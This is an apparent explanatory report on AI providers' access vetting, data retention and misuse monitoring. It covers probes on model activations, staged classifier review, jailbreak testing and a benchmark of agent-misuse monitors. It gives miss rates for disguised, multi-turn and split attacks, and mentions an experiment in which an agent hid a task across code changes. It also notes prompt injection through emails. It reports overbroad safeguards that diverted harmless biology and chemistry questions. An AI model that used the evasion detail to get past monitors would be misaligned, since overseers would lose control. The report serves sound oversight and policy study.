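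Restricting access also lets staff give each customer far more attention. If one employee looked after 20 organisations, ten employees could cover the roughly 200 in Glasswing. At the same ratio, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would need 60 million employees. Specialized Access limits each organisation to 25 people. With that limit, 200 organisations would have at most 5,000 users in total, and a reviewer could learn what normal work looks like in each team.

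A vetted programme loses this advantage as it grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber capabilities, and it already admits individuals to Defense Access. At that scale, automated systems have to make most of the decisions. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but still being refused as an individual, although Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. Support staff said they could not escalate the case.

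### How a model reaches the public

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone got Fable 5, which had additional classifiers. When the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic therefore controlled public use mainly by withholding some of the model's abilities, while it gave those abilities to approved organisations and controlled their use through checks and contracts.

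A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that Anthropic judged strong enough but acknowledged were too broad, and they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. So the release came sooner partly because Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would block more harmless work.

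Anthropic based its confidence on tests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid bug-hunting programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first trial. Anthropic did not expect to prevent every jailbreak, but aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. Within days, the Amazon finding described earlier led to the government's order and then to stricter classifiers.

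A provider can lift safeguards in one field and keep them in others. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on. It now runs separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, again share one underlying model.

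Providers can also release a model's results while restricting the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never writes a prompt to Mythos, so the customer can't steer the model towards an attack. This requires less trust in the customer than direct access does. A list of flaws in somebody else's code would still be useful to a criminal, and Anthropic intends the scanner only for code the customer owns.

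OpenAI first made GPT-5.5 generally available, then two weeks later offered a small group GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Days later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of the existing GPT-5.6.

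### Who is left out

Selecting users by the size of the systems they protect favours large organisations almost by definition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access may find flaws and build products that an excluded competitor can't match, while the AI company gains customers for a model it calls too dangerous to sell openly. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the selection was fair. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June.

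Starting with large organisations has a reasonable defence. If a few hundred can have the model first, choosing those whose failure would hurt the most people protects many who will never use the model. Fixing a flaw in widely used software also protects the small businesses that rely on it. Anthropic has also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, where many maintainers are volunteers. These points address the objection about public safety better than the one about competition between security companies.

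Independent researchers are better off than they were in April, since Anthropic and OpenAI now both accept individuals. But individuals still can't join Anthropic's tiers for offensive work, and a consultant who works alone can't easily qualify by registering a business, because a small firm without an established accreditation needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. The liability terms in OpenAI's business contract may also deter small firms, which are less able than a bank to absorb a large claim.

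Foreign applicants face a further obstacle. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but an honest company can't remove them by improving its own conduct. Approval also may not last. The law firm HSF Kramer says the June directive raised doubts about relying on American models at all, and cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to approved organisations.

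The companies could address part of the complaint about gatekeeping by publishing how many applicants they refuse, by country and size, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. That helps someone who sent the wrong document, but Anthropic also decides the second application.

### Does vetting prevent misuse?

The clearest results concern the benefits of access. According to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. That count shows that defenders could use the model, but not how many attackers the vetting kept out. Anthropic also wrote that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck.

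OpenAI states in its application form that it expects its checks, together with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse meaningfully but not to prevent all of it. This is plausible, because an attacker would have to create a convincing organisation or steal access from a real one. But neither company's programme rules include figures for rejected impostors, removed participants or stolen accounts. Even a low number of known cases would be hard to interpret, since criminals may not apply at all and may instead try to get past the safeguards on a public model or download one that nobody monitors.

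A useful study would compare serious misuse per user between vetted and unvetted people who have similar model capabilities unlocked. No provider is likely to run it, because it would mean giving the unlocked model to people it had not checked. Providers could more safely submit test applications with false credentials and count how many are approved, or ask outside testers to misuse an approved account and measure how long detection takes. These tests would be worthwhile because approval relaxes the blocks on a user's requests, so safety then depends more on the initial check and later monitoring.

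Vetting users also does not address the harm that a model with reduced safeguards can cause through its own misaligned behaviour, a risk that OpenAI acknowledges. For example, a background check on a penetration tester cannot establish whether the model will attack only the systems that the tester has permission to attack.

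## What do providers record, and how long do they keep it?

Identity checks and application forms come before a user's first prompt. To learn what the user does afterwards, a provider needs records of the user's exchanges with the model or data derived from them, and it can investigate only what it has recorded and not yet deleted.

### What a log contains

A log entry for one request typically holds the prompt, any attached files, the model's answer, the account, the time and technical details such as which model was used. OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs by default for nearly every feature of its API, though not for speech transcription. It treats account details, billing records and usage statistics separately, as "system data". OpenAI can store a customer's content in Europe at the customer's request, but the system data may still go elsewhere.

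Consumer apps can collect much more. If someone photographs a rash with an Android phone and asks Gemini what it is, Google collects the photo, the question and the answer, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The notice also lists the model's thinking steps, summaries of chats, device identifiers, crash reports and a general location, which can come from the network address or from the home address in the person's Google account. If the phone's permissions allow it, the app also collects call and message logs, contacts, a list of installed apps and what is on the screen. If Gemini browses the web for the user, the record can include cookies that hold login information for other sites.

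Software then derives further records from the exchange. A classifier adds a score, and another model may add a summary, as in Anthropic's monitoring of computer use. For a security model it offers to selected customers, Google Cloud also turns logs into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are short, overlapping runs of text that let software find similar passages without comparing whole documents. Other records describe an account over time. Google records how often someone uses Gemini and keeps that information until the person deletes their Google account. Anthropic keeps a business customer's activity feed for six years.

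Providers can keep records derived from a chat for longer than the chat itself. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. An old score could help Anthropic recognise a repeat offender, but once the chat is deleted, nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

### Retention periods

The table below shows how long the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini kept chats as of early December 2026. The figures come from Google's notice, last revised on 29 June with further answers added on 10 August, and from two undated help articles, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

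| Kind of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Google's general deletion times |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | No separate period | 72 hours |
| Used for training | No fixed period; a de-identified copy can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period |
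| Flagged | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Longer if preventing abuse requires it |
| Read by a reviewer | No separate period | No separate period | Up to 3 years |

For most people, the largest record is probably the chat history they can see, because ChatGPT and Claude keep it until the user deletes it. Deleting a chat does not always remove everything. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the user's library stays there after the user deletes the chat it came from. Anthropic stops using a deleted chat for future training, but cannot remove the chat from a model already trained on it. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read, even after the user deletes their activity.

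Sending feedback can also make a provider keep data for longer, which few users are likely to expect. Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs up or thumbs down for five years. Google normally keeps a Gemini chat for 72 hours if the user has turned off activity saving. If that user sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats. It keeps reviewed feedback and the accompanying chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

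Business products have different retention periods. The next table draws on OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the companies' rules for enterprise administrators, also as of early December 2026. A dash means the category does not apply or has no separate figure.

| Product | Ordinary exchanges | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged exchanges |
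|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | – | Longer if the law or preventing harm requires it |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | – | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | – | 55 days |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | No abuse log unless flagged | – | Up to 90 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until deleted, or as the workspace's policy sets | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
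| Claude Enterprise | Until deleted, or a period of at least 30 days that the customer sets | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | As the administrator sets, for example 3 months, 18 months, 3 years or no limit | 72 hours with history off | – |

OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default, and Google does not train on its abuse monitoring logs. Some API features also store data for the customer's own use. OpenAI keeps a stored conversation until the customer deletes it, so a developer who sees "30 days" in the documentation may still have much older text on OpenAI's servers.

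A provider can change these periods without changing the product. Google began logging prompts and answers from paying Gemini API customers on 13 December 2024, according to a notice published by the software developer Simon Willison. A court can also order a provider to keep data it would otherwise delete.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) requires the provider's approval and applies only to certain features. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several features that ZDR doesn't cover. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, data from the containers in which Claude runs code for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. If a law firm with ZDR uploads a contract as a stored file, Anthropic keeps a copy until the firm deletes it. OpenAI also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of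 the abuse logs but still lets other features store it.

Even the covered features have exceptions, including one for suspected images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans images and files as they arrive and keeps any suspect image for a person to review, whatever the customer's contract. It says the law requires it to report apparent abuse material. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Because an image can be stored once a classifier flags it, a reviewer could also see a harmless medical photo.

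Providers may also keep classifier results. Anthropic keeps them for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI promises to exclude customer content from its logs, but it classes classifier scores as metadata, so its wording allows it to keep them. The promise also doesn't cover usage statistics or billing data. If a company has turned on metrics in Claude Code, Anthropic may keep data about the productivity of that company's programmers.

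The largest exception is for flagged content, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years even under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first give written notice, and may then store and read what its classifiers flag. These exceptions make sense, because otherwise a criminal could avoid investigation by signing a ZDR agreement. But content flagged by mistake can also be kept for up to two years, so the value of ZDR to an honest customer depends partly on how accurate the classifiers are.

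Companies also define zero data retention (ZDR) differently. For its restricted security model, Google Cloud logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the customer's own cloud environment. Google says this meets ZDR standards for customers with a negotiated master agreement, because it has no right to have people read those logs. A company whose duties forbid any stored copy could not rely on that definition.

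### The rule of 9 June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) by default for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and answers from every Covered Model for at least 30 days on every platform (its own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry), even for customers who had ZDR. Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their API traffic for up to 30 days or their chats for longer. Organisations with ZDR had to accept storage or stay with older models.

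Organisations can limit data retention to part of their work. On Anthropic's own platform, they can turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero data retention (ZDR) for the others. On Microsoft's platform, they need a separate subscription for the new models.

Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. CMOtech UK, a trade news site, reports that Anthropic also wants to detect new jailbreaks and block fewer harmless requests. Blocking fewer harmless requests would benefit ordinary users, since Fable 5's first filters were too broad.

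These reasons support storing requests together, but they do not explain the choice of 30 days. A 30-day log would contain all the evidence if an attacker made a few hundred attempts in one afternoon. It would not cover a three-month espionage campaign unless a classifier flagged the early requests before they were deleted.

Anthropic also said it would use the data only for safety and not to train new Claude models. Reducing false alarms presumably still means testing or training classifiers on some of it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also reports that Anthropic promised to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days. Anthropic may keep data longer for flagged content, safety investigations and legal duties.

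Anthropic later gave eligible organisations a temporary exemption that lets them use the Fable models under ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, and its classifiers still check requests as they arrive. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026.

### How Amazon and Google apply it

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, applied the rule by requiring customers who wanted Fable 5 in June to choose a mode called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Without it, AWS's Bedrock service rejected their requests. In its launch announcement, AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary.

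AWS has since replaced that arrangement. According to its current documentation, which covers Fable 5.2, AWS asks customers to choose a mode called "aws_review". It keeps the exchanges for up to 30 days, carries out any human review itself and shares nothing with Anthropic. It treats customers who chose the old mode the same way. This resolves the earlier contradiction between Amazon's account of data sharing and Anthropic's statement that Bedrock data stays in AWS.

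AWS says in one document that people may review flagged traffic, but in another it allows review of any request to these models. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to data centres in other regions, AWS stores the exchanges where it processes them. An administrator can prevent both the review and the storage by blocking the mode across the organisation, but then nobody there can use Fable without an exemption.

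The new arrangement protects customers better but may weaken Anthropic's case for the rule. The copying networks that Anthropic exposed in February spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms. If only AWS can see what passes through Bedrock, Anthropic cannot compare those prompts with the ones it receives directly. AWS could warn Anthropic without sharing the text, but its documentation does not describe a way to do this.

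Google still tells customers in its Cloud documentation that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic writes that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic's software may analyse the data inside Google's systems, since Google mentions that model providers run automated tools on the logs, but a hospital's lawyers would want written confirmation of this.

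### Who may read a conversation

A provider can store a conversation without anyone reading it. OpenAI says authorised staff or contractors may look at a consumer's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle a legal matter, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. OpenAI limits access to people who need it for their work, trains them in privacy and logs what they open.

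Google's reviewers also read a subset of Gemini chats to judge the quality of the answers and suggest better ones, so someone may read a chat even if it does not look suspicious. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, but still warns people not to enter anything confidential. Turning off activity saving stops review for product improvement but not for safety.

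By default, no Anthropic employee can read data kept under the Covered Models rule. A flag from the company's automated systems can lead to human review, but only by a small group of approved reviewers. Each access is logged, and the reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. The log discourages snooping and helps later investigations, but it does not stop an approved reviewer from reading something private. Eligible organisations can get their own record of access to their data and add encryption keys that they control.

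Whether a provider's employees may read a customer's prompts can depend on the customer's contract. Google Cloud lets its employees read flagged Gemini prompts from customers who accepted its standard online terms, but by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. A start-up is therefore more exposed to review than a large bank that sends the same prompt. Customers' own encryption keys do not prevent this review, because Google does not use those keys for its abuse monitoring logs.

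### What privacy policies can tell us

Most users could learn about these practices only from the providers' documents. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tracks how those documents changed up to August 2025. The study covers 11 companies. For nine of them, it uses 74 versions of their privacy policies, collected from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It leaves out the main policies of the other two, Google and Meta, because they cover far more than AI. It also uses 115 supplementary documents.

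Software matched the sentences in each policy with those in the next version and marked them as added, deleted or modified. Two of the researchers then sorted the 3,463 changes by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest. Changes were most common in the passages on what the company collects and on particular countries or groups of users. Product launches and regulators' actions were the main causes. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI added more disclosures and user controls related to training.

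The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% longer than general software policies in 2019. By 2025 the median policy required roughly the reading level of a student near the end of a university degree. About 75% of sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". That was down from 81% in 2023 but slightly above the 72% an earlier study found for general software in 2021.

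The researchers compared ten current policies, counting OpenAI's European version separately. Eight described a retention period, but only the policy from the French company Mistral specified which kind of information the period applied to. This is a problem for readers, though the other companies may publish these details elsewhere. Anthropic's two-year and seven-year limits, for instance, appear in help articles, which users have to know about and check again when they change.

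The measures of style also have limits. "OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days" can be accurate even though it contains the vague word "may". A readability formula counts syllables and sentence length but doesn't test whether anyone understood the text. The comparison with older software policies cannot separate the effect of AI from a general trend towards longer policies.

A policy mainly sets out what a company allows itself to do. If OpenAI's policy lets it keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, it may delete most of them after two days, or a fault may leave some on a server for a year. The policy wouldn't show which had happened, and finding out would require inspecting the storage systems and deletion records.

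## How is misuse found among billions of messages?

Providers can choose the few conversations that a person examines by monitoring in stages, running a check that uses little compute on every message and checks that use more compute on whatever it flags.

### From the first check to a ban

The first stage can run while the user waits. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists and hash matching among the company's tools. Hash matching turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time. In ChatGPT's image generator, for example, OpenAI checks each prompt and uploaded picture before the model starts, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

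A more capable and more expensive model can then re-examine whatever the first stage flags. One kind reads the provider's written rules along with the text and identifies which rules the text breaks, so staff can change a rule without training a new classifier. OpenAI has an internal model of this kind, the Safety Reasoner, and has published smaller ones called gpt-oss-safeguard. The internal and published models both did better than GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model, in an OpenAI test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

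Next, the provider can add up the results for each account. One flag may come from a curious question, whereas ten flags in a week about the same poison look more serious. OpenAI says its systems analyse behaviour as well as content, but it does not say how many flags, or which ones, lead to a review.

Human reviewers at OpenAI then look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. In the most serious cases, that investigation can end with a report to the police. OpenAI says that in its child safety work, its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it.

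If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI can disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Some penalties are milder. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that ChatGPT now responds to attempts to obtain sexual material involving children with a warning and a link to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account and a report to the authorities.

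### How a probe reads a model's activations

Checking every message with a second language model is expensive. If the second model is as capable as the first, it can double the cost of answering. A probe avoids most of that expense by reusing calculations the first model has already made.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in one layer after another. The activations carry information about what the text means, which the model needs to produce its answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from a layer and turns them into a score. The simplest kind has one weight for each number in the list:

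score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, and w is the list of weights. The product w·x₁ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Developers find the weights by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The provider then flags any text whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

A probe adds only a small calculation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The best probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

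Averaging over every token fails when a harmful request is hidden in a long document. A 50-token request inside 900,000 tokens of computer code makes up one part in 18,000 of the average. In Google DeepMind's tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden this way. A probe that calculated a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and kept only the highest missed 3% of the long attacks. Taking the highest value risks false alarms, because a long text offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. Another design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

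### What Google DeepMind measured

The researchers built their probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They chose cyberattacks because these requests closely resemble questions from people who defend computers. Their harmless examples included ordinary coding and chat prompts, with personal details removed, and security questions such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Security experts selected and labelled short attack requests. The researchers also hid such requests in long documents, spread them over several turns, applied publicly known jailbreaks to them, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise them in a story.

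They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples. The final tests used kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, since real users also write things that developers did not anticipate. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
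|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
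| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe performed about as well as the language model overall, but both missed many of the disguised attacks. An attacker who can rephrase a request therefore has a fair chance of evading either one.

In setting the threshold, the researchers also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rarer than ordinary prompts. In an earlier version, they gave missed attacks a fifth of their later weight. That version raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% for the later one, but it missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of disguised ones.

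Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another combination did slightly better than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The tests covered users' messages but not the model's answers. Google has since used these findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini.

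### One conversation in a million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose people hold one billion conversations with a model each day and one in a million is serious misuse. At this base rate, there are 1,000 misuse conversations to find each day. A first classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second model that takes more compute to run then keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

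| | Serious misuse | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept by the second stage | about 900 | about 10,000 |

After the first stage, only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

In this formula, p is the base rate, c is the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The result depends heavily on p. If the same classifier looked for something that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, such as a common kind of spam, about half of its flags would be correct.

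The second stage makes human review feasible. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each case and works seven hours a day, checking a million flags would take about 24,000 reviewers. Checking the 10,900 that remain after the second stage would take about 260. Roughly one in 12 of those remaining cases would be real, and the two stages together would miss about 100 of the 1,000 serious cases.

The other 11 of every 12 cases are innocent people's conversations. At 10,000 a day, employees or contractors would read more than 3.6 million harmless conversations a year. That is a tiny share of the total, but nurses who ask about lethal doses and novelists who write about murder are more likely to have their conversations read than people who ask for recipes.

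This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so the second is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation if the first already has. In practice, both are likely to misjudge the same difficult cases. In Google DeepMind's figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless questions about security, and a first-stage classifier would probably pass on many of these security questions. If the second stage kept 14% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 140,000 harmless conversations would reach human reviewers each day. Only about one in 155 of the conversations they reviewed would be real misuse, and the provider would need about 3,400 reviewers.

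A provider could raise the threshold and send fewer people's chats to reviewers, but it would then miss more misuse. It could also let the software act alone. No one would then read the harmless conversations, but mistakes would go uncorrected unless the user appealed. That may be acceptable when the software blocks an answer, since the user can rephrase the question, but it is much harder to defend when the software bans someone.

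### Counting flags by account

A provider can avoid many of these false alarms by counting the flags on each account and waiting for several before it responds. Suppose the billion daily conversations come from a billion people who each hold 30 a month, and the first classifier wrongly flags a random 0.1% of harmless conversations. About 30 million innocent people would get at least one flag in a month, but only about 4,000 would get three or more.

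However, some legitimate users are falsely flagged more often than others. A computer security teacher may trigger the classifier every working day and would soon have more flags than a criminal who asked one dangerous question. Waiting for a third flag also lets the criminal make two attempts before anyone reviews them. Providers could reasonably wait for several flags before reviewing suspected spam or fraud, but review a single flag immediately when it concerns something like a biological weapon.

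Counting the messages flagged on each account works best against people who have to keep trying. In one of Google DeepMind's experiments, a language model that disguised attack requests got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer in 26% of single attempts. Starting afresh each time worked better than letting the attacking model learn from its failures. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others. But failed attempts can also trigger the monitor, and a provider that counts these alerts may notice the account before an attempt succeeds.

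### Misuse that builds up over many requests

Some misuse raises few flags because each request looks harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures how well monitors catch such misuse of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Researchers at Oxford assembled about 6,200 transcripts. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In others, the agent obeys a harmful instruction in an email or other outside source that it opens. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

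A monitor built on Google's Gemma 4 caught 78% of split requests when it received only the agent's latest message, and 96% when it received the whole conversation so far. But the version that received the whole conversation did little better than chance when the harmful instruction came from outside, because it judged what people asked for. A version that judged what the agent did caught 94% of the split requests and nearly all of the outside instructions.

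The researchers also checked whether the flag came at a useful time. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email to trick people into revealing passwords, sends it, logs in with the stolen passwords and mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag on the opening message would interrupt users who have done nothing wrong, and one after the last email would come too late. The researchers gave credit only if the first flag came between the point when the agent first committed to a harmful action and the point when it completed the goal. By this measure, the best monitor succeeded in only half of the split-request cases, mostly because monitors flagged too early.

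With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider investigating the user might disagree, since a refused request for help with stealing passwords is still evidence of what the user wanted.

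These figures probably overstate how well the monitors work. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used, and nobody in the test was trying to fool the monitor. A 10% limit on false alarms would also be far too high for a whole consumer service, because it would allow 100 million false flags per billion conversations.

### Why linking events requires stored data

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if the provider has kept something from last week, though not necessarily the full text. The benchmark paper cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Giving the monitor more history did not expose the agent, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. A provider could similarly store a short summary or a score for each account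 and delete the conversations.

A score is of little help, though, when the provider learns something new. If staff discover a jailbreak today and want to know who used it last week, they have to search last week's prompts. They also need the text to judge an appeal. Applying a new probe to old conversations requires the text too, because an ordinary transcript does not contain the model's activations and the provider would have to run the text through the model again.

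Linking accounts requires still more data about innocent people. To find accounts that share a payment card, a provider has to keep payment details for all its customers. Anthropic used payment records, together with timing and repeated wording, to uncover the copying of Claude described earlier.

Investigations can also uncover direct attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes* cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on an AI-assisted espionage campaign as evidence that models already make attackers more capable. Reports like these are good evidence that linking records can expose organised misuse. They cannot show how much misuse this method misses, because a company can describe only the campaigns it has found, and it chooses which of those to publish.

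### A classifier for images of child abuse

Images pose a similar problem, but here OpenAI has published more about its errors. Hash matching compares images with lists of known fingerprints, so it finds only images that someone has already identified. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers, which covers child sexual abuse material, therefore recommends also using classifiers to find new images. On 16 November 2026, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced OpenAI's own classifier, which the company offers free to vetted organisations. One of the classifier's scores estimates whether an image came from an AI system.

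Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 showed abuse, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 20, so reviewers would see fewer private family photographs. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits OpenAI's statement that it roughly doubled.

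Three companies tested the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures describe what happened after a flag and the third describes the share of cases the classifier found, so the three cannot be ranked against each other.

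OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had called for such documents in April in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. The card shows a serious weakness in the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main score detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If real images resemble the test images, Black children get less protection. Other developers' classifiers may be better or worse, but nobody outside those companies can tell without similar figures.

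### What providers do not publish

The large providers do not publish comparable figures for the classifiers that monitor conversations. Outsiders do not know what share of real misuse these classifiers miss, how often they flag harmless conversations in daily use, or how many people's chats employees read. Anthropic came closest by publishing how often Fable 5's first safeguards intervened, but it did not say how many of the affected sessions were harmless.

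Miss rates are hard to measure. In the worked example, about 100 serious cases remain among the nearly one billion conversations that no reviewer sees. Staff reading these conversations at random would have to go through about ten million to find one case. Testers could instead send disguised attacks through ordinary accounts and count how many the system catches. This would take less work and spare users' privacy, but the result would depend on how closely the testers imitated real attackers.

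False alarms are much easier to count. Reviewers already decide whether each flag was justified, so a provider could publish how many flags they dismissed, how many people those flags concerned and how many appeals succeeded. Publishing these figures would not show attackers how to avoid the classifier, though it might embarrass a provider whose reviewers dismiss most flags.

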